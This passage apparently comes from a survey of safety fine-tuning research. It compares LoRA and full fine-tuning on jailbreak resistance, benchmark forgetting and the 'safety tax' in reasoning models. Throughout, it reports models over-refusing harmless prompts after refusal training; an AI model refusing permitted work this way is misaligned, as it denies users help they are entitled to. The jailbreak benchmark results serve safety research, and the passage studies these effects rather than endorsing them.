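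The original Llama model may have lost points on format too. After full refusal training on a mixture of safety and general data, it scored 63.41 on MMLU, nine points above its original score. The 12,000 general examples probably taught it to state its answer first, since they are unlikely to have taught it so much about law, history and the other subjects in MMLU.

Scores on the other benchmarks fell less. After full refusal training, Llama's MATH-500 score dropped from 45.8 to 32.6 (a 29% relative loss) and its HumanEval score from 68.63 to 66.28 (3%), compared with an 83% relative loss on MMLU. Even Mistral kept nearly all of its coding score after this training, possibly because HumanEval's prompts look very little like jailbreaks. The drop in mathematics could reflect either refusals or weaker reasoning.

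One way to separate refusal from lost ability on MMLU is to skip the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If the correct letter gets the highest probability as often as it did before fine-tuning, the model has kept its knowledge and only stopped expressing it. Researchers could also report refusals, badly formatted answers and wrong answers separately.

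The same recipe damaged some models much more than others, even within one model family. Full-parameter refusal training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by only three points, but it lowered the larger Qwen2.5-14B's score from 75.49 to 45.18. With LoRA, the 14B model scored 73.25.

### Over-refusal with LoRA

The LoRA models in this comparison kept nearly all of their benchmark scores, but this is weak evidence against over-refusal because MMLU, MATH-500 and HumanEval contain almost nothing that resembles a jailbreak. A model could refuse most harmless role-play prompts without scoring lower on any of the three.

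Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found this kind of over-refusal with a small adapter. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rank-16 LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each layer, about 6.8 million parameters, or less than 0.1% of the model. For training data, they sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the 2,388 prompts on which the model sometimes, but not always, gave a harmful answer. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses. They trained one adapter on the harder half of these prompts and another on a random half, each with a single pass through 1,194 prompts.

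| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | Refusal of harmless jailbreak look-alikes (%) | Refusal of plain harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5 | 20–22 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8 | 28–32 | 4.7 |
| Harder half of the jailbreaks | 2.1 | 80–84 | 32.0 |
| Random half of the jailbreaks | 3.1 | 74–79 | 35.7 |

The control adapter, trained on the same number of ordinary prompts, raised refusals of look-alikes by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak data rather than from LoRA training itself. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two jailbreak adapters refused 90% to 94% of the look-alikes and 44% to 55% of plain harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues reduced these rates by adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, but the 8B model still refused 30% to 51% of the look-alikes in the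 test sets.

This experiment had no full fine-tuning run for comparison. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, trained models both ways and tested them on XSTest. They used LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes images and text, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one setup they trained a finished model further on safety data and 5,000 general examples, and in the other they mixed the safety data into the model's original training data. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered, so higher is better.

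| Model and setup | Before (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, added afterwards | 91.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| 7B, mixed in | 91.2 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| 13B, added afterwards | 85.2 | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| 13B, mixed in | 85.2 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Full fine-tuning did better in two of the comparisons and LoRA in the other two. With 250 prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so only the six-point gap on the 13B model hints at a real difference. All of these runs included general data, so the result may not carry over to training on safety data alone, where Mou and colleagues saw the worst damage. Still, it is evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning always causes more over-refusal than LoRA.

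### Refusing too much and too little

A model can over-refuse and still be easy to jailbreak. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models on 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, which consists largely of plain harmful questions. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 59.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 6.0%, but its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell only from 55.5% to 47.8%. Over-refusal rose by 36 points for Gemma-2-9B and 45 for Qwen3-8B, while attack success fell by 15 and 16 points.

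By contrast, the fully tuned models in Mou and colleagues' experiment stopped nearly all attacks. The training data probably account for much of the difference. SafeEdit's harmful requests come inside jailbreaks, so a model trained on them learns to refuse disguised requests. A model trained on plain harmful questions learns to react to dangerous words, which a jailbreak can avoid and a harmless question may contain. The starting models also differed, since Mou and colleagues used models that already had instruction and safety training.

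Nguyen and colleagues also tried ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. With ORPO, Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% and its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 34.4%, both much lower than with supervised fine-tuning. ORPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning on both measures for the other two models. The training sets were not identical, because ORPO needed a rejected response for each harmful prompt. Still, the result shows that over-refusal does not rise in a fixed ratio to safety.

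### How much safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early and influential study, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. They used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses, mostly refusals, to 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for up to four epochs.

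A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the models much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues attributed these refusals to the prompts' wording and called the problem "lexical overfitting". They tested for it with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, so each prompt accounted for two percentage points of the refusal rate.

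*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) later noted that the extra safety data had no examples aimed at reducing over-refusal. When dangerous-sounding words appear mainly in prompts the model should refuse, training does little to teach it to recognize harmless uses, and adding more such prompts strengthens the association between those words and refusal.

Zong and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied their safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples and kept the general data fixed. With more safety data, the models resisted jailbreaks better and still answered most of XSTest's safe prompts. This may be because the dataset paired each safe image with both a harmful request that was refused and a harmless request that was answered, so a larger sample also added harmless examples.

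These harmless examples were not enough to prevent excessive refusals without general data. When Zong and colleagues trained the 7B model on the safety set alone, it answered only 41.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 91.2%. Its average score on general vision-language benchmarks barely changed, from 61.42 to 61.57. This is further evidence that a model can keep its benchmark scores and still refuse far too much. It isn't clear whether this was a LoRA run. The paper describes it as one, but a companion result in the same table matches the paper's full fine-tuning figures elsewhere.

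The wording of the responses matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of safe response: a bare refusal, an explanation of why the request is a problem, and both together. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless prompts than the others at every safety set size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

Mou and colleagues tested what happens when safety data arrive in stages, as when a developer keeps finding new attacks. They split SafeEdit's 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. With full DPO, Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 53.26, then 52.87, then 44.65, and its attack success rate on WildJailbreak ended at 8.65%. With LoRA refusal training, the MMLU score ended at 53.70 and the attack success rate at 1.50%, but the two runs also used different losses, so the difference can't be attributed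 to LoRA alone. It is fairer to compare staged full DPO with full DPO on all 15 kinds at once, which left Llama safer, with an attack success rate of 6.45%, but with an MMLU score of only 11.83. The score fell far less when the same jailbreaks came in stages, so the amount of safety data cannot fully explain the collapse.

### Training length and learning rate

Lu and colleagues tracked refusals during training in a close copy of Bianchi and colleagues' setup, with 1,000 refusal examples and 20,000 Alpaca examples. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts and also more look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts and more than 20% of the look-alikes. Stopping earlier would have lowered both rates, making the models more helpful but less safe, without teaching them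 to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Some of the change did not show up in the model's answers. Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would give one of a fixed list of refusals when asked an ordinary question, how a hurricane forms. It reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, though the quality of the model's responses held up. They generated text by always taking the most likely token, which hides a 10% chance of refusal, but a user whose model samples tokens at random could get one.

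The usual safeguard against training for too long is to stop when the loss on held-out validation data is lowest, and Bianchi and colleagues chose their final models this way. This is a good check for memorization, but it can miss over-refusal. If the validation data come from the same mixture as the training data, they contain few or no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the loss can keep falling while over-refusal gets worse. Over-refusal can also appear before a model has seen any example twice, as it did when Gupta and colleagues trained for a single pass. To catch it, a developer needs to test the model during training on a separate set of these harmless prompts.

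In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of about one billion parameters at several learning rates until they overfitted, using conversations that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. At equal training loss, higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability.

Their explanation is that a larger step changes the model's internal representations more for each unit of progress on the loss. The change in representations grows roughly in proportion to the step size, but the improvement in loss has diminishing returns. If a full step lowers the loss by 1 and a half step lowers it by 0.75, the half step makes three-quarters of the progress with half the change. Over many steps, a model trained with a low learning rate can reach the same loss while staying closer to its original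 representations.

Two fully tuned baselines can therefore have the same training loss on the same refusals and still differ in how much ability they keep. The final loss shows whether a baseline fitted its data, but not whether it lost more ability than necessary. Rofin and colleagues measured general ability, not refusals, so another experiment would be needed to show that a lower learning rate also reduces over-refusal.

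The starting model also affects how well fine-tuning works. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which longer pre-training improves the base model but makes it perform worse after fine-tuning. The paper proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, this always happens with enough pre-training unless something limits large changes to the weights, and that limiting them can also reduce how well the model learns the new task.

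Rofin and colleagues trace the effect to the end of pre-training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. This leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have larger effects on its output. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training, sharpness stayed flat during that time and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting in later fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. If they are right, differences in pre-training could partly explain why the same full refusal training lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 51 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by only three.

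## Forgetting: what models lose in reasoning ability

Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's scores on the same capability test before and after safety training. It is easiest to see in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers call forgetting in these models the "safety tax".

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ on reasoning problems such as mathematics or coding. If θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training and θ for the weights after it, the safety tax is

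T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

If a model scores 60 before training and 52 after, its tax is 8 points. If its score rises to 63 instead, the tax is zero.

A small drop in a model's average score can hide a larger loss on one benchmark. Sun and colleagues describe their training method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", and on a seven-billion-parameter model the average over five benchmarks fell by only 0.7 points, from 65.5 to 64.8. But accuracy on one of the five, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on other benchmarks offset part of that loss. Random error also inflates the measured tax, because T cannot be negative. If training left a model's ability unchanged, and chance moved the difference between its two scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average tax over many repeats would be about 2 points rather than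 zero.

Sun and colleagues also work out when a single training step causes forgetting. Let g_s be the list of slopes of the safety loss with respect to the weights, and let g_r be the same list for a reasoning loss, defined as −J. A small step on the safety loss with learning rate η lowers J by about

−η g_s · g_r.

If the changes that improve safety also improve reasoning, the dot product of the two lists is positive and the step does no harm. If it is negative, reasoning gets worse in proportion to the size of the step. This approximation holds only for small steps, as does the similar one that explains how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

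### Why reasoning models show it clearly

A reasoning model learns to write out long reasoning either by imitating worked solutions or through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Both kinds tend to be less safe than ordinary chat models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. The reasoning version gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary version. The two versions also differed in their training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

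Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the rate of harmful answers at all four model sizes they tested. The largest rise was from 31.7% to 40.8%, in the 1.7B model. The smallest, from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model, could be due to chance.

Developers therefore usually add safety in a second stage, after the model has learned to reason. The model starts that stage with a high reasoning score, and the safety data may contain no mathematics, so researchers can simply compare scores before and after. Long solutions may also magnify slight damage. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. Real models can correct some of their own mistakes, which reduces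 the effect.

### The two-stage experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Safety Tax*. Their experiment followed the order DeepSeek used to build R1, with reasoning training first and safety training second. To save the cost of the first stage, they downloaded three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The main one, s1.1-32B, is Qwen-32B-Instruct trained to reason using about 1,000 worked solutions.

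For the second stage they used full fine-tuning, with five passes through 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They ran it separately with two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal** gives every harmful request the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- **SafeChain** gives each request several paragraphs of its own reasoning before the refusal. When a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the working considers why someone might ask, what the law forbids and what harm an answer could do.

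The reasoning tests were MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each), and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that drew an answer a classifier judged harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
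|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning average by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 that reasoning training had added. On AIME, correct answers fell from 12 to 4. DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts. For each point of safety gained, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average by about 0.52 points and SafeChain by about 0.24.

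DirectRefusal reduced the other two models' reasoning ability by a similar amount. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 55.6 to 40.4 and LIMO-32B from 49.5 to 34.8. SafeChain's results were less consistent. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own. Its safety also improved little, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

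### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on distilled models

All of these runs trained every weight. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with both full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA. They used three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs: a 7B and a 14B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. They ran full fine-tuning for five epochs and LoRA for ten, and tested the model after every epoch.

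The safety benchmarks were StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests, and BeaverTails. The reasoning benchmarks were AIME, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, which consists of short Python problems. The models answered each reasoning question eight times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, enough for very long working.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning made unsafe models safe but reduced their accuracy. The LoRA models were about as accurate as the originals and about as safe as the fully tuned models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the difference in accuracy to full fine-tuning changing the weights in many directions that refusal does not need.

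LoRA did not entirely prevent the loss of reasoning ability. With rank-4 adapters, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on AIME and the coding tests but scored slightly lower on GPQA. They were about three percentage points less safe than the fully tuned model. The 14B model had a small but persistent drop in reasoning. Choosing the best of ten LoRA checkpoints by their test scores probably overstates LoRA's performance a little, especially on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

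A larger gap in the evidence is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks. LoRA and full fine-tuning may look equally safe on plain requests but differ on disguised ones. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, LoRA let through more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning.

### Measurements from 2026

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tax on s1.1-7B, again using full fine-tuning. It used three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal; STAR-1, whose reasoning refers to written safety policies; and R1-ACT, whose reasoning first assesses whether a request is harmful. The reasoning average covers GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety figure is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts.

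| Safety data | Reasoning average (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Safe answers (%) | XSTest safe prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 20.0 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

Three models with nearly the same safety score lost 39, 17 and 37 points in reasoning ability. All three runs trained every weight, so the gap of more than 20 points between the largest and smallest losses came from the choice of data. Including written-out reasoning in the data was not enough to prevent this loss, since R1-ACT includes it and did almost as much damage as DirectRefusal.

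Xie and colleagues also fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as Huang and colleagues. The model's GPQA score fell to 35.4 in both experiments, but its MATH-500 score fell to 74.4 in one and 48.8 in the other. A gap of about 26 points from nearly the same recipe is a reason not to read much into the exact loss measured in any single experiment.

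A low tax can also mean that the model learned nothing. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, which adds an adapter to a model compressed to four bits per weight. The reasoning average stayed at 58.0, but the share of safe answers also stayed at 38.3%.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from the Qwen3 family, using rank-32 LoRA on two attention matrices. The table gives the models' results before and after training on DirectRefusal. The reasoning average covers AIME, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

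| Model | Reasoning average (%) | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Refusal of XSTest safe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 → 40.6 | 68.4 → 43.9 | 5.2 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 → 64.0 | 52.7 → 38.5 | 1.2 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 → 74.3 | 38.2 → 33.1 | 0.8 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 → 78.0 | 35.1 → 24.4 | 0.4 → 37.6 |

The smallest model lost 4.3 points in reasoning, and the loss had disappeared by 8B parameters. But the larger models became only modestly safer and refused about a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so the small loss could be due to the adapter, the newer models or the limited safety gain.

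LoRA can also cause severe forgetting. When Lee and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on safety data generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a different model of similar size, Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. This is strong evidence that LoRA does not protect reasoning with every dataset.

Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would reduce reasoning ability as much as supervised training. Sun and colleagues found that it also reduced reasoning ability, but usually by less than in the DirectRefusal experiments. They trained DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and a reward for safe responses. The average score over five benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 3.8 points. With Alpha-Align, a reinforcement learning method designed for safety, the 14B model lost 9.0 points.

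### Losses over repeated rounds

If a developer runs safety training many times, a small loss in each round could add up. When Mou and colleagues added their jailbreaks in three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points on MMLU under full DPO and 0.8 under LoRA refusal training. Most of the loss under full DPO came in the third round, when the score fell by 8.2 points, after drops of 1.2 and 0.4 in the first two.

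Other results from the same test show little or no accumulation. Qwen2.5-7B started at 70.43 on MMLU and ended at 69.75 with full DPO and 69.83 with LoRA. Llama's MATH-500 score rose from 45.8 to 47.6 with full DPO. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, Llama lost more with LoRA (7.43 to 7.16) than with full DPO (7.43 to 7.28).

The two arms also used different objectives, but this is unlikely to explain the gap in MMLU after three rounds. In the single-round experiments on Llama, full fine-tuning cut MMLU sharply and LoRA barely changed it, whichever objective was used. The difference in objectives may well explain why LoRA refusal training ended with fewer successful jailbreaks than full DPO, since refusal training was safer than DPO in the single-round runs with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

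The formal definition needs adjusting for repeated rounds. The score changes from each round add up to the total change, but the taxes may not, because the formula counts every gain as zero. For example, Llama's MMLU score under LoRA fell by 0.42 points, then by another 0.52, and then rose by 0.16. The three taxes sum to 0.94 points, but the model ended only 0.78 points below its starting score.

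### Lost skill or hidden skill

As with MMLU, a lower reasoning score can come from refusals or badly formatted answers instead of lost ability. A reasoning model may also stop reasoning too early. Huang and colleagues reported accuracy but not refusal counts for the reasoning tests, so their 30.9-point drop could come from any mixture of these problems and lost ability.

The clearest evidence that the fully tuned model retains skills it doesn't show comes from coding. EvalPlus, the software that Xue and Mirzasoleiman adapted to score HumanEval and MBPP, normally starts each of the model's responses with a sentence announcing a Python script that solves the problem. They found that this opening in effect forced the fully tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. They removed it, partly because it also made reasoning models skip their reasoning steps. Some of the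 coding loss they measured is therefore refusal by a model that can still program. Comparing scores with and without the opening would measure how much of the loss is due to refusal.

Refusals probably don't explain all of the loss in reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues found that the R1-ACT model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts but its reasoning score fell 37 points, while the STAR-1 model answered only 49% and fell 17 points. Qwen3-4B started refusing a third of those prompts and kept its reasoning score. These rates are only a rough guide, because XSTest's prompts sound dangerous and mathematics problems do not. Counting refusals on the mathematics problems themselves would be better. Xue, Qi and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B, which refused 96% of GSM8K problems after safety training.

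Shorter reasoning could explain much of the loss from DirectRefusal, which trains the model on a one-sentence thought. If training had only stopped s1.1-32B from reasoning at length, its score should have returned to roughly that of Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model it came from. That would be a drop of 22.6 points, 73% of the actual 30.9. The remaining 8.3 points need another explanation, such as refusals or damage to the underlying skill.

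Lee and colleagues tested the effect of short thoughts more directly. They removed the thinking from the refusals in their safety data but kept it in the harmless examples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B then averaged 64.1 on reasoning, compared with 67.6 when the refusals included thinking. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may destabilize the model's behavior, though they acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate this cause.

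SafeChain training can also shorten a model's reasoning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B found a Spanish swear word beginning with "f" after a long search through its memory. After SafeChain training, it searched for less time and wrongly concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent. A researcher could test whether the tuned model still has the skill by making it continue reasoning to the original length. If accuracy recovered, the model had kept the skill but stopped using it.

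How a model is tested can affect its score as much as training does. Xie and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 19.2 on MATH-500, while Mou and colleagues scored the same model at 71.2. The 52-point gap must come from differences in prompts, length limits, sampling and grading. Xie and colleagues allowed only 5,000 tokens for the working and the answer together, which may have cut off many responses. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the ordinary Qwen model's 57.4. After R1-ACT it scored 4.3, well below what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options. Lost knowledge alone cannot explain a score that low, nor can it explain Llama's 9.34 on MMLU.

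Xie and colleagues argue that the drop in reasoning scores comes from training on text unlike the model's own. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's solutions to MATH-500 problems became less similar to its original solutions, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a refusal or a wrong solution will differ from the original whatever produced it. Stronger evidence comes from having the model reword the DirectRefusal responses before full fine-tuning, which left it with a reasoning average of 48.7 instead of 18.5. The wording of the safety data clearly affects how far the score falls, but this does not establish whether the model at 18.5 had lost its skill or only stopped showing it.

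A low score would be evidence of erased skill if it persisted after a researcher had ruled out refusals, short working and grading errors, and had given the model many attempts at each problem. The researcher could also test how easily the model relearned the skill. If a few worked solutions restored the score, the ability was probably still there, but if the model needed as much training as it did the first time, the ability was probably gone. For s1.1-32B, the test would have to use very few solutions, because the model needed only about 1,000 to learn to reason originally.

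## How full and low-rank updates change the weights

Refusal training changes weight matrices that also process every other input, such as arithmetic problems. How much an update disturbs that processing depends on its size and the directions in which it acts. Researchers study the directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into parts that each have one input direction and one output direction.

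### Singular value decomposition

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. For an input x, the whole matrix computes

Wx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term takes the amount of x that lies along one input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and adds the result to the output along the matching output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few give the matrix's main directions.

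The SVD of an update ΔW splits it into parts, each with one input direction. The update changes the output for x only if x has a component along at least one of these directions. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 parts, while a full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096.

Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. Stable rank accounts for their sizes by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. A 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has rank 2 but a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.11, because one singular value is much larger than the other. If both entries are 3, the stable rank is 2.

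### How widely a full safety update spreads

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured the stable rank of the change that full refusal training made to each layer of their 14-billion-parameter model, and found it was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. At a stable rank of 40, the strongest direction accounts for 1/40, or 2.5%, of the update's squared size, so the best rank-1 copy would miss the other 97.5%. Yet rank-1 adapters made the same model about as safe on plain harmful requests as full fine-tuning did. Most of the full update was therefore unnecessary for refusing those requests.

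Stable rank alone can't establish whether these extra changes harmed reasoning, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect, because it measures how widely an update is spread across directions, not which abilities depend on those directions. The updates' stable ranks of 40 to 100 are also high only compared with LoRA's. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise has a stable rank of about 1,000, so these updates are fairly concentrated.

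Full fine-tuning on non-safety data also spreads updates across many directions. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that the updates covered roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a measure that is related to stable rank but never lower than it, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 40 to 100.

LoRA updates often have a lower stable rank than their set rank allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two RoBERTa models on three language-understanding tasks, with ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the set rank. They also found that accuracy on new examples of the task fell once the stable rank of the merged weights passed a certain point, and they argue that LoRA works well because the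 stable rank of its updates stays low.

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that making an adapter spread its update more evenly reduced forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow updates protect a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Hausa instructions and Czech–English translation, changing one feed-forward matrix in each layer. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting each token. They measured spread by effective rank, which is based on entropy and gives higher values than stable rank (1.75 instead of 1.11 for the matrix with singular values 3 and 1).

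| Training | Effective rank (maximum 896) | Perplexity on training mixture | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 896 | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with a reward for spreading | 888 | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| LoRA with a cap on its strongest direction | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 |
| Every weight in the same matrices | – | 5.64 | 16.56 |

The adapter that spread its update almost evenly across directions learned the mixture slightly better and forgot much less, which is good evidence that acting in many directions does not by itself cause forgetting. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because capping the strongest direction gave most of the same benefit, and Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Their model was small, and none of the data concerned safety.

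### Overlap with the model's main directions

A second explanation concerns which directions an update uses. Mou and colleagues start from the SVD formula. If the update's input directions are at right angles to the main input directions of the original matrix, the update doesn't change the output for inputs that lie entirely along those main directions. Training can then change the response to jailbreaks without changing the response to arithmetic problems, provided that only the jailbreaks have a component along the update's input directions.

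In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, although the LoRA models kept more of their abilities. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, which may be why their updates were larger. Adding general data to full fine-tuning also made its updates larger, and it usually reduced the damage to the models' abilities. The total size of an update is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will forget.

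They then recorded the models' internal representations at the last token of 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, and measured how far training had shifted these representations in each layer. Refusal training with LoRA shifted the representations of harmless prompts less than full fine-tuning did, and those of jailbreaks more. This fits the geometric account, but the larger shift on harmless prompts under full fine-tuning could also come from over-refusal. The model starts generating its reply from the last token of the prompt, so a model that has started to refuse harmless prompts should show a large shift there even if its other abilities are intact. Full fine-tuning also stopped more jailbreaks than LoRA, despite shifting their representations less.

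In the most direct test, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight matrix's update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. They calculated the cosine between every pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and used the largest of the 64 values as the overlap. They reported the five matrices with the most overlap in each model, where the values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

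### Problems with the overlap measure

The largest cosine can understate how much an update direction overlaps with the eight main directions. A direction spread evenly over all eight would have a cosine of only 0.35 with each, even though it lay entirely within their span. The low LoRA values still imply little overlap. If all eight cosines are below 0.1, their squares sum to less than 0.08, so less than 8% of the squared length of any update direction lies in that span. For full fine-tuning, a cosine above 0.4 implies only that at least 16% of one direction's squared length lies there.

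LoRA's overlap is also close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 large matrices, which gives about 14,000 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be about 0.06 if the directions were random. LoRA could get near this level without learning anything about safety, because the input directions of its update come entirely from the matrix A, which starts out random and may change little in a short run at a low learning rate.

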